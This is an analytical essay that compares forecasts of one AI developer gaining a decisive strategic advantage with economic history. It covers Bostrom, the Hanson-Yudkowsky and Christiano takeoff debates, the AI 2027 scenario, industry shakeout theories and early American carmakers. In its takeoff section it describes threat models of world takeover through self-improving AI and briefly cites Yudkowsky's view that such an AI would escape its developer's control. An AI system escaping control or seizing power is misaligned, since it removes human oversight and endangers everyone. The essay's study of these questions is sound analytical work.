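# Does economic history support the forecast that one AI developer will gain a decisive lead?

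## The forecast and what history can test

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. Some forecasters think one developer will eventually pull so far ahead that its rivals can never catch up, mainly because a good enough AI system would help its owner build the next one faster. Other forecasters expect AI to develop like most technologies, with several firms staying close together at the front and the leader's discoveries soon spreading to the rest.

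People who expect one AI developer to gain a decisive lead cite the atomic bomb, and doubters cite the Industrial Revolution. The automobile, aircraft, semiconductor and internet industries offer more ordinary evidence, since each had early leaders and what happened to them is documented. How relevant those outcomes are to AI depends on the exact forecast, which its supporters define in different ways.

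The products at issue are frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Each is a giant neural network, software whose behaviour comes from billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts automatically. Developers first train the network to predict text, using roughly the whole internet as data, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

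Computation accounts for much of the expense. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that training its successor, GPT-4, took 2 × 10²⁵, almost seventy times as many. In the scenario, a leading company spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) adds that good training data is getting scarcer and that developers compete hard for talent. A developer has to pay for training before the model earns anything, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Large fixed costs like this keep most organisations out, which is one reason to expect few survivors.

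### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The terms for the most extreme version of the forecast come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group on the book, gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA): a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. A project that used its DSA could form a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that the holder could also be too cautious or too ethical to use the advantage, or could try and fail through bad luck.

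Bostrom starts from the gap between the leading project and the next one. He tabulated the lags in earlier races for strategic technologies, and in Grace's summary the leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether a lead of that length is decisive depends on the length of the takeoff, Bostrom's term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a project six months ahead can finish it before any other begins, but if it lasts decades, the next project reaches each stage only six months later and the lead matters little.

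A head start matters more when capability grows faster. At a steady rate of growth, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom adds that because the leader's progress keeps accelerating, a second project might be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if the second project's own takeoff has already begun. Leaks of ideas would narrow the gap, and governments might regulate the leader or seize its winnings.

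The atomic bomb shows how hard such a lead is to interpret. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he considers the monopoly a real decisive strategic advantage that went unused because the moral, economic, political and human consequences of a nuclear war of conquest would have been too severe.

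Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States' early lead in nuclear weapons was decisive. One suggested that the country could have struck Soviet cities with its few bombs, built more while the enemy was in disarray, and gone on to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have conquered the rest of Europe. That doubt seems reasonable, since planes had to carry the early bombs past a fairly good Soviet air force. Grace's own point matters more for forecasts about companies, because she argued that the United States was a large fraction of the world and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder.

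The member who imagined strikes on Soviet cities also cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Both precedents come from conquest or war, where the winner can stop the loser from ever trying again, whereas a firm that wins customers usually cannot stop its rivals from competing again.

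### One project against the rest of the world

Six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing over whether one project could outgrow everyone else. They debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. Their collected debate opens with Hanson's chapter *Fund UberTool?*, about an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools and expects to take over most of the economy that way.

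Yudkowsky thought something like this could happen with AI. Hanson disagreed, drawing partly on his nine years as an AI researcher. In a passage that Grace reproduces, he recalls that he never saw one choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting lots of details right mattered much more. If he is right, there is no single insight for one project to find and keep, and a leader's advantage consists of many small improvements that other groups are also making.

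Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was. The main advocate of gradual change is now Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone works out how to build a very powerful AI, someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version, which would already transform the economy and the balance of military power.

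Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). The log quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that the world economy will complete a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth the world economy has known, and Christiano expected AI to have large effects sooner than believers in a sudden jump did.

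He argues that the leader will have close rivals, partly because investors have reason to fund them. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and profit from it in the meantime. On this account, investors always fund such valuable intermediate products, so the leader always has competitors with something nearly as good.

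Yudkowsky answered that nearly identical technologies often produce very different results. He could not think of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they do not build spaceships. His most exact example was a nuclear reactor, in which the reaction grows only if each neutron triggers, on average, more than one new neutron. Over 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons by a factor of about 22,000, while an average of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000, although the two designs differ by a fifth of a percent. An AI system that is mediocre at improving itself could be just below such a threshold, and its successor a month later could be just above it.

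Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argues that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could jump as a side effect, whereas AI developers pursue it deliberately and should achieve it gradually. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He argued that the human case still proves that a small change in design can make a very wide range of abilities possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

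Both men's examples tend to blur the size of a jump with how long its maker remains the only one to have made it, and I find it useful to separate the two.

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump, and the Soviet Union made the same one four years later. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that sudden jumps occur, but weaker evidence that rivals fail to follow, unless the jump itself lets the leader shut them out, which he expects of AI. He also expects the AI to escape its developer's control and everyone to die, so the developer would not win either.

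In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano roughly estimated how much more productive a team would have to become to outpace the rest of the world. A team with a $1 billion budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase, making it equivalent to a $10 trillion effort, which is still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce everybody, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy might be enough. Christiano partly agreed. If AI research abruptly went from a small part of the world's activity to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

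Budgets have grown substantially since 2014, which weakens his figure. For a company with the $40 billion that *AI 2027* allots to computing, the same calculation gives a 250-fold increase, which is still enormous. The growth in budgets also fits a remark in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions held up, that computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's picture of AI would suggest. If progress depends on expensive hardware, the richest developer is more likely to win than a small team in a basement.

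Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than they first appear to. Christiano accepts that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he doubts that change will be that fast. If change is slower, he expects small groups to sell or lease their technology and larger groups to overtake them. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a broader view that people often attribute to Christiano, which is that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful, technology will spread through trade and theft, and coalitions will form against the front-runner. The claim about coalitions is the weakest, because the second- to tenth-strongest countries could in principle combine against the strongest but seldom do.

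### The commercial and military versions

Anthropic made a more modest forecast in its 2023 investor deck, where it suggested that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might become impossible to catch. Unlike most predictions in this field, this one included dates. It concerned the ranking of developers, so it could come true even if rivals stayed in business and sold many slightly worse models.

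Quirke and colleagues write that frontier developers act on a stronger commercial expectation, that whoever has the most capable general-purpose models will capture the vast majority of the market. They attribute this expectation to the cost of training and to the habit of bringing every question to one chatbot, which leaves better specialised models without users. They also worry that the hope of capturing the market tempts companies to hurry releases and under-report risks. Several of them work at Martian, which has a commercial interest in the alternative they recommend, software that routes each question to the most suitable of many models. Their paper is better evidence of what developers hope for than of what will happen.

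In the military version of the forecast, the competitors are countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He treats the contest with China as a matter of survival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead might grow into a decisive one. In its account, a group that automates AI research improves its systems faster and faster, interferes with its adversaries' AI projects, and builds up an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. Much of this depends on ordinary industry, because the leader has to build factories and chips faster than anyone else.

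*AI 2027* is the most specific about the size of the lead. Its front-runner is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and the other developers begin three to nine months behind. In early 2026, several competitors match or beat the model OpenBrain has on the market, one of them with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run), and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027, helped by spies who stole one of OpenBrain's models. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are releasing systems close to what OpenBrain had in January.

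So the leader in this scenario is never years ahead, but each month of its lead comes to represent more research progress. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research on algorithms 25-fold, while DeepCent's speed up its own 10-fold. At those rates, DeepCent would need five months to make the progress OpenBrain makes in two. These multipliers are assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and they think the 2027 events could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

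### Leading, monopolising and ruling

People who say that one developer will "win" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that one firm will lead, with the best product or the largest share of sales. A stronger claim is that one firm will hold nearly the whole market. The strongest is that one firm will gain power that no coalition of rivals and governments can contest, and only this claim amounts to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

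Evidence for a milder claim does not establish a stronger one. A firm can lead for years with a third of the market. A monopolist still has to obey courts, pay taxes and keep its customers, and Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing other people's. Grace adds that copies of one AI model could together be more capable than humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies and use them for different ends, as usually happens with new technologies.

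Uncontested power does not have to begin with a monopoly either, and sales figures would show very little of OpenBrain's advantages in the forecast. The company keeps its strongest systems for its own research and sells cheaper, weaker ones. In August 2027 it has about 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be an unremarkable market share. The American government can also change the contest in ways that no ordinary competitor can. It draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent, and it asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

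Industrial history can directly test the claims about leadership and monopoly. Using sales records from carmakers, aircraft makers, chip companies and internet firms, researchers can see how often an early leader stayed ahead, how often it gained nearly the whole market, and what displaced the leaders that fell behind.

Economic history cannot directly test whether an AI developer could gain uncontested power. No carmaker or chip company has ever become stronger than every coalition that might oppose it, but this could be either because such power is impossible or because it needed a technology nobody yet had. History can test the steps that would lead there: how long rivals took to copy a breakthrough, whether leaders sold their best technology or kept it to themselves, and whether governments stepped in when one firm grew too strong. Christiano wrote in 2014 that any argument for a decisive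 strategic advantage from AI has to be an argument that AI is an unusual technology, and judging such an argument requires knowing what happened with ordinary technologies.

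## How new industries shrink to a few firms

New industries usually attract more firms than they can support. Dozens or even hundreds of companies start making a product, most of them leave while total sales are still rising, and a few large producers remain. Economists call this sequence the industry life cycle. Its middle part, when the number of producers falls sharply while output keeps growing, is the shakeout. For AI to end with a single developer, this process would have to go further than it normally does.

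*Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (Gort and Klepper, 1982) gives the standard description of how new industries shrink to a few firms. It follows 46 products, including nylon, penicillin, computers and the insecticide DDT, and compares the number of producers, prices, quantities and patents as each market aged. It counts a firm as leaving when it stopped making the product, even if it still made other products, so a shakeout, or sharp fall in the number of producers, can happen without a wave of bankruptcies.

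Gort and Klepper divided the life cycle into five stages according to net entry, the number of firms that join a market minus the number that leave. Stage 1 has at most several sellers. Many firms enter in stage 2, and entry and exit roughly balance in stage 3. Stage 4 is the shakeout, when more firms leave than enter, and in stage 5 the number of firms settles at a lower level. Agarwal and Gort (1996) later counted entry and exit separately and found that entry peaks early in stage 2 and exit peaks in stage 4. The number of firms therefore falls during a shakeout partly because firms leave faster, and not only because fewer enter.

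Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, checked the pattern on 33 products, 31 of them from the original 46, with new counts of firms up to 1991. The number of producers reached a distinct peak in 26 of the 33. The peak came five years after the product's introduction for electric shavers, 11 years for nuclear reactors, and 53 years for gyroscopes and outboard motors. The median for the 26 products was 25 years. Prices generally fell and output generally grew. In Gort and Klepper's data, shakeouts came sooner where prices fell faster.

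This is good evidence that shakeouts are common, although Agarwal had to leave out products such as DDT that had gone off the market. It is much weaker evidence about whether one firm takes the lead, because a count of firms doesn't measure their size. An industry with 20 producers could have one firm with most of the sales or 20 firms of equal size.

### Why most producers leave

Gort and Klepper attribute this pattern to a change in who has the most useful knowledge. When a product is new, much of the knowledge useful for making it lies outside the existing producers, and people who have it can start a firm that competes well. As the market matures, the producers' accumulated experience becomes more valuable than anything an outsider can bring. Few new firms then enter, and inefficient ones have to leave. Some exits also result from trial and error, since many founders who join a rush discover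 a few years later that their product or method is not good enough.

Other economists have looked for a technological change that would make many firms leave at about the same time. James Utterback and Fernando Suárez (1993) pointed to the dominant design, the product form that makers and buyers settle on. Early typewriters, for example, came in many forms, some of which hid the line being typed. Around 1900 Underwood's machine, which kept the line visible, became the model for the rest of the industry. Once buyers know what they want, firms compete mainly on cost and scale. Firms committed to the losing forms drop out, and newcomers can no longer enter with a new idea of what the product should be. But several firms can build the same design, so this process leaves one survivor only if a single firm controls the design, for instance through a patent.

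Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute the fall in the number of firms to one large innovation. In their model, a first invention draws firms in. A later one makes it economical to produce on a much larger scale, and firms that fail to adopt it have to leave. They estimated the model on the American car tyre industry, which had a dramatic shakeout in the 1920s. The data suggested that the cause was the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine for mixing rubber with other ingredients. The number of cars sold did not seem to explain the shakeout. The tyre industry had other major inventions, but none seems to have raised the best firm size enough to cause another shakeout.

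In a hypothetical market where buyers want 10 million tyres a year and firms are most efficient when each makes 50,000, there is room for 200 firms. If a new machine raises the efficient output to 500,000, only 20 can survive, or somewhat more if cheaper tyres increase sales. The efficient output would have to be close to total demand to leave room for only one firm.

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) presents a theory in which the advantage of large firms builds up gradually, without any special event. Suppose that an improvement in production costs $50,000 to develop and saves $1 a unit. A firm selling 100,000 units would come out $50,000 ahead, while a firm selling 10,000 units would lose $40,000 and so declines the project. Firms selling more than 50,000 units lower their costs and expand, which makes the next improvement even more worthwhile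 for them. Competition among them then pushes the price down, and the small firm has to accept the lower price with its old costs.

In Klepper's theory, firms take time to grow, so the large ones tend to be those that entered early and were good at innovation. A head start is therefore more valuable than in the other two theories. Klepper also expected firms to put more of their effort into cutting production costs as an industry ages, and these are the improvements whose value depends most directly on how many units a firm sells.

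The same arithmetic suggests why several firms survive. Take two firms that sell 120,000 and 100,000 units. Both gain from the $50,000 improvement, and an improvement that saves a dollar a unit would benefit only the larger one if it cost between $100,000 and $120,000. Both therefore have an advantage over the small firm but little over each other. Copying further weakens the advantage of size. If the small firm can copy the improvement for $5,000, it saves $10,000 and is $5,000 better off. Klepper's mechanism would leave one firm only if the leader were already far larger than the second-largest and its improvements were hard to copy.

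In *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, Klepper and Simons (1997) tested three theories of the shakeout on the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. They concluded that innovation had contributed to the growing dominance of some early entrants, and that neither a dominant design nor any particular invention had set off the shakeouts. This contradicts Jovanovic and MacDonald's account of the tyre industry. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, no theory fitted completely, but the evidence favoured increasing returns to research.

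Klepper was comparing his own theory with its rivals, which is a reason for some caution. Independent evidence is mixed. In 11 of the 20 technical products Agarwal studied, patenting peaked while the number of firms was falling, which fits the idea that innovation continues through the shakeout. But patent counts do not distinguish new products from cheaper ways of making old ones, so they cannot be used to choose between Klepper's theory and that of Utterback and Suárez. Geroski and Mazzucato applied three textbook models to the number of American carmakers over time and found that none easily explained its huge early rise and fall.

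### Learning by producing

A firm can also get cheaper simply by producing, as workers become faster and managers remove bottlenecks. The usual formula for this learning curve is

c(Q) = c₁Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output (everything the firm has made so far), c(Q) is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b measures how fast the firm learns. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, a typical early estimate for aircraft. A product whose first unit costs $100 then costs $80 for the second unit, $64 for the fourth and about $11 for the thousandth.

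On a learning curve, the firm that has made the most units has the lowest costs, so it can charge the lowest price and go on to make even more. But its cost advantage shrinks over time if a rival produces at the same rate. Suppose two firms each produce 100 units a month and one starts six months earlier. A month after the second firm begins, the leader has made 700 units and the follower 100, and the leader's costs are 47 percent lower. Five years later the totals are 6,700 and 6,100, and the leader's costs are only 3 percent lower. The gap narrows because each doubling of total output takes longer than the last, so a six-month head start becomes a smaller fraction of a doubling.

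This is the opposite of Bostrom's case, in which progress speeds up and a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. On an ordinary learning curve, the leader keeps its cost advantage only by continuing to outsell the follower. If it always sells twice as much, its costs stay about 20 percent lower. The leader also has to keep what it learns to itself. When engineers change jobs or suppliers pass on good methods, some of the leader's experience lowers its rivals' costs. If all of it does, the Q in the formula becomes the whole industry's output and no firm has an advantage.

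### Products that improve as more people use them

Network effects work through customers instead of costs. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the simplest case, since nobody can call a person who doesn't have one. Ten subscribers can make 45 pairs, and 100 can make 4,950. The effect can also be indirect. People choose a computer operating system partly for the programs that run on it, and programmers write for the system that most people have.

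Some products become more useful as more people use them. If two such products are incompatible and otherwise similar, a new user has reason to choose the one with more users, which gives the next new user a stronger reason to do the same. This can produce a near-monopoly. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) gives the example of operating systems for personal computers, which appeared in the early 1980s. About a decade later, Windows had about 90 percent of the market.

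The result depends on several conditions, and incompatibility between competing products is probably the most important. Telephone companies connect their networks, so a customer of the smallest can call a customer of the largest, and the network effect benefits every company. The result is also less likely if users can easily keep two products at once or want different things from them. A network effect can also have limits, because someone who talks to 30 people gains little when the ten-millionth stranger joins.

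### Spending that rises with the market

In many industries, a larger market has room for more firms. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, John Sutton explained why other industries remain concentrated however large they become. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sometimes technology sets this cost, as when every entrant must build a plant of a minimum size. In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and those that spend more attract more customers. As the market grows, winning those customers is worth more, so firms raise their spending to match, which increases the sunk cost of competing.

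In a textbook model, a growing market has room for more firms only if sales grow faster than each firm's sunk cost. The model assumes that identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and that buyers spend a fixed total S on the product. If there are N firms, each earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost F. Firms keep entering until that profit just covers F, so the number of firms is roughly the square root of S/F. With sales of $10 billion and a sunk cost of $400 million, there is room for five firms. If sales grow to $1 trillion and the sunk cost stays the same, there is room for 50. But if each firm's sunk cost also rises a hundredfold, to $40 billion, there is still room for only five.

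High costs alone therefore do not imply a monopoly. In this model, a second firm stays out only if F exceeds a quarter of S, because its earnings from half the market would then not cover F. *AI 2027* allots $40 billion to one company's computing, which would shut out a second developer only if customers spent less than $160 billion over the period in which the firms had to recover that cost. Real firms are not identical and may compete harder on price than the model assumes, which would leave room for fewer. Even so, the number of survivors depends on the cost relative to the market, so a developer's costs can grow for years without reducing that number if sales grow as fast.

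Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. It predicts that when spending on advertising or research wins customers, concentration in large markets will not fall below a certain level. The theory sets no maximum, so network effects, luck or other factors can make an industry much more concentrated than that.

### When luck picks the survivors

Beraja and Buera built a model in which luck alone decides who survives. All firms start small, with high production costs. Each has the same constant chance of finding a production method that makes it large and lowers its costs. In an alternative reading of the model, the firm finds a star product like the iPhone instead. Firms that have not yet succeeded decide whether to keep going or give up.

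The number of firms that become large is not random, even though chance decides which ones do. Suppose that three large firms would each make $6 million a year, while four would each lose money. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a permanent income of $6 million a year is worth $200 million. If two firms are already large, a lone small firm with a 2 percent chance of success each year has an expected gain of $4 million a year from trying, so staying is worthwhile as long as it loses less than that. Once a third firm becomes large, a fourth would be unprofitable, so the small firm leaves. These dollar figures are invented, but Beraja and Buera use the same interest rate and chance of success in their numerical example, which also ends with three firms.

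The model assumes that the industry is profitable enough for at least one firm to enter, so at least one large firm always remains. Exactly one remains if a challenger to a single large incumbent would expect to lose money, even after counting its own chance of becoming large. A big cost advantage for large firms does not guarantee that only one will remain. Even in the most extreme version, where small firms cannot produce anything until they become large, there may be room for several profitable large firms. In that version, every potential entrant joins, and the remaining small firms all leave at once when the last of those places is taken. If large firms have no cost advantage, the number of firms never changes.

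Between these extremes the shakeout can be slow, since each small firm has a reason to hold on, hoping others will quit first. New firms may also rush in shortly before the shakeout. A late entrant faces more large competitors than an early one did, but it waits less time before the small firms disappear and the survivors divide their customers. A surge of new companies is therefore poor evidence that an industry is far from its shakeout.

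Beraja and Buera also assume that each firm grows from small to large only once and that large firms never leave, so a leader in their model cannot pull further ahead of the other large firms or lose its place to a newcomer. The model is useful for explaining why an industry narrows to a few firms, but it cannot show whether one of them might outgrow the others.

One study compared 155 digital and AI industries in the United States with the early car industry, using data on firms that had raised venture capital. In almost all of the 155, the number of active firms had peaked only in recent years, which suggests that these industries are early in their life cycles. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio for carmakers was 33 when they were most numerous, and in a few digital industries, including video platforms, it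 was about 120. In the study's model, wider differences in size lead to a sharper shakeout. However, the sample excludes research groups inside established companies, which include some of the strongest AI developers.

Beraja and Buera conclude from these figures that governments can mostly wait to see whether digital industries become too concentrated, and subsidise small competitors if they do. This advice is reasonable for an ordinary monopoly, but it assumes that the government can still act after the industry has concentrated, which would not be true if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage.

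### Industries without a shakeout

Seven of Agarwal's 33 products showed no peak in the number of producers by 1991: ball-point pens, combination locks, contact lenses, gas turbines, heat pumps, microfilm readers and video cassette recorders. Some of these markets may just have been young, since contact lenses and video recorders had become prominent only in the previous few decades.

The American laser industry is a more informative exception. It began in 1961, and its output and number of producers grew for more than 30 years. Surgical lasers and metal-cutting lasers were different products with different customers, so success with one gave a firm little advantage in the other. *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) used lasers to test a model in which firms grow by entering new submarkets and shrink when old ones disappear. Newcomers can keep finding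 openings as long as new uses keep appearing.

The laser industry eventually had a shakeout. In the late 1980s a technical advance in one submarket made it worthwhile to develop a type of laser that could replace several others, and from 1996 the number of producers fell. Frontier models look more like this later type of laser, since the same model can write software, translate and answer medical questions. If general models remain better than specialised ones at most tasks, AI has fewer sheltered niches than the early laser industry had, and a shakeout among developers becomes more likely. That alone is not a reason to expect only one developer to survive.

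Much of the research on shakeouts uses the same few industries, and they are not typical. In a workshop lecture, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper called cars, tyres, penicillin and television "extreme cases" and lasers the "exception that proves the rule". A theory based on the first four will probably exaggerate how far an average industry shrinks. Even these four were oligopolies, markets with a few large sellers, rather than monopolies.

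## Automobiles from Olds and Ford to General Motors and Toyota

Cars are one of Klepper's extreme cases. The American industry began in 1895 and had 272 producers in 1909 but only nine in 1941. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001) traces all 725 firms that entered the industry up to 1966. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms entered. By 1910 more firms were leaving than entering, although sales were still growing fast. Only 15 firms entered in the 44 years after 1922.

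Ford and General Motors (GM) together made 38 percent of American cars in 1911 and more than 60 percent in the 1920s. Walter Chrysler built Chrysler out of two struggling carmakers, and after 1930 the three companies together made more than 80 percent.

None of the three was a pioneer, meaning the first firm to sell a new kind of product. The brothers Charles and Frank Duryea usually get credit for the first American company to make cars for sale. It built 13 of them in 1896 and closed before the end of the decade. About 68 other firms had entered the industry by 1900, and Ford did not start selling cars until 1903.

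Olds Motor Works was the first company to make cars in large numbers. It built 425 in 1901 and roughly 4,000 in 1903, about a third of the national total, and was the largest producer from 1903 to 1905. It lost the lead because of a quarrel between Ransom Olds, who wanted to go on making a small, cheap car, and his financial backers, who preferred bigger and more expensive ones. Olds left in 1904 to found another carmaker, Reo, and by 1906 Ford was the largest producer. GM bought what remained of Olds Motor Works in 1908.

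The other early leaders, which Klepper's workshop slides list as Locomobile, Cadillac and Jeffery, did not keep their positions as independent firms either. Cadillac joined GM, Jeffery became Nash, and 13 other firms, including Ford and Buick, reached the top ten later.

### Which carmakers lasted

Entering early helped a firm survive, though not at first. Klepper compared the 219 firms that entered by 1904 with the 271 that entered from 1905 to 1909 and the 235 that entered later. For about seven years after entry, firms in all three groups left the industry at similar rates. But at age 15, a firm from the earliest group was 76 percent less likely to leave in a given year than a similar firm from the latest group, and at age 25 it was 90 percent less likely.

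Klepper takes the widening gap as evidence for his theory that improvements are worth more to larger firms. He argues that if early entrants had benefited only from a particular invention or more practice, their advantage should have faded as the other firms grew. In his model of the car industry, early entrants pull ahead even though rivals copy every improvement for free after one period. So followers may not catch up, even if they copy quickly, when the leader keeps making improvements that only a large firm can afford.

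Some of the gap may instead reflect market conditions, because the estimates compare firms at the same age rather than in the same year. The earliest entrants turned 15 between 1910 and 1919, when the car market was booming, while many late entrants reached that age during the price competition of the 1920s or in the Depression.

Prior experience also mattered. Nearly half of the entrants, 352, had no relevant experience that Klepper could identify. Compared with these, established firms that moved into cars from other businesses were about 34 percent less likely to leave the industry in a given year, and firms that already made carriages, bicycles or engines were about 56 percent less likely. Klepper's records include several carriage and wagon makers among the 120 established firms that entered, which contradicts Steve Blank's claim in *Blind to Disruption* that only one of more than 4,000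 American carriage makers, Studebaker, turned to cars.

A third source of experience was working for another carmaker. Klepper counted 145 spin-offs, new firms founded by people who had worked for an existing firm in the same industry and left. On average, spin-offs were about 43 percent less likely to leave the industry in a given year than firms with inexperienced founders, and the most successful ones came from the best firms. He estimated that the chance of leaving was a further 60 percent or so lower for spin-offs from the country's largest producer, but this estimate is imprecise and rests on few cases.

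Spin-offs also help to explain why the industry gathered around Detroit, which attracted only 15 percent of all entrants but 37 percent of the spin-offs. Olds, Cadillac, Buick and Ford, four successful early firms, happened to be in the area. Their former employees founded 22 carmakers, from which another 19 descended. Ten of the twelve later Detroit firms that joined the industry's production leaders belonged to this family. No Detroit firm with inexperienced founders lasted more than ten years, so being in Detroit was not enough to ensure survival.

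Knowledge also left Olds through its suppliers. Henry Leland made engines for Olds, and when he took charge of Cadillac he put an improved version of the same engine in his first car. The Dodge brothers also supplied engines to Olds, then to Ford, and later made their own cars. Economists call it a spillover when one firm pays to develop knowledge and rivals use it to lower their costs or improve their products.

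Klepper writes in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (2007) that employees often left automakers because they disagreed with their employer about what to build, as Ransom Olds did. His *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc* (2007) compares these exits with the departures, many of them from Fairchild, that created Silicon Valley's chip companies.

*Scaling Production*, a paper for a business history conference, disputes Klepper's explanation. It argues that Detroit was already ahead by 1903, too early for spin-offs to be the main cause, and attributes the city's success to several firms that worked out, by trial and error, how to manufacture cars in quantity. It also questions whether some of the most important spin-offs were spin-offs at all. The label is debatable for Ford, which Klepper counts as a descendant of Cadillac because Henry Ford had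 helped to found the company that became Cadillac after he left. If the paper is right, Detroit's carmakers learned less from one another than Klepper thought. But on both accounts, several firms learned to make cars well at about the same time, and the largest could not prevent it.

### Attempts at control by patent and merger

Some carmakers tried to control the industry through the courts. In 1879 George Selden, a lawyer from Rochester, New York, applied for a patent on a road vehicle with a petrol engine. He then used every delay the rules allowed, and the Patent Office did not grant the patent until 1895. Its 17-year term began only when it was granted, so Selden held his rights just as an industry that could pay for them appeared.

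The Electric Vehicle Company bought those rights in 1899 and began to sue manufacturers. In 1903 a group of manufacturers settled with the company and formed the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers. Members paid a royalty of 1.25 percent on their cars, and a five-person board decided who else could have a licence. The board turned Henry Ford down. Frederic Smith of Olds opposed him most strongly of the board's members, because Olds had the most to lose from another maker of cheap cars in Detroit. That October the Electric Vehicle Company sued Ford.

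In *Electric Vehicle Co. v. Duerr* (1909), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York accepted the plaintiffs' claim that their patent covered every modern petrol car. Ford appealed and won in January 1911.

The appeal depended on which type of engine Selden's patent covered. Noyes (1911), in *Columbia Motor Car Co. v. C. A. Duerr & Co*, explained for the appeal court that Selden had modified an engine by George Brayton, in which fuel burns gradually as it enters the cylinder. Ford and the others used a type developed from Nikolaus Otto's, in which the cylinder fills with fuel and air, the piston compresses the mixture, and a spark explodes it all at once. Selden could claim only his own version of the Brayton engine, not every petrol engine in a vehicle, because Brayton had already driven boats and a streetcar with his. Carmakers did not use Selden's version.

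Noyes added that if Selden had adapted the Otto engine instead, his patent would have covered the modern automobile. So the attempt at control failed partly because of a technical choice Selden made in the 1870s. Even so, a victory in 1911 would have lasted only until the patent expired the next year, and it would have benefited an association of competing firms. Ford became the country's largest carmaker while the suit was pending.

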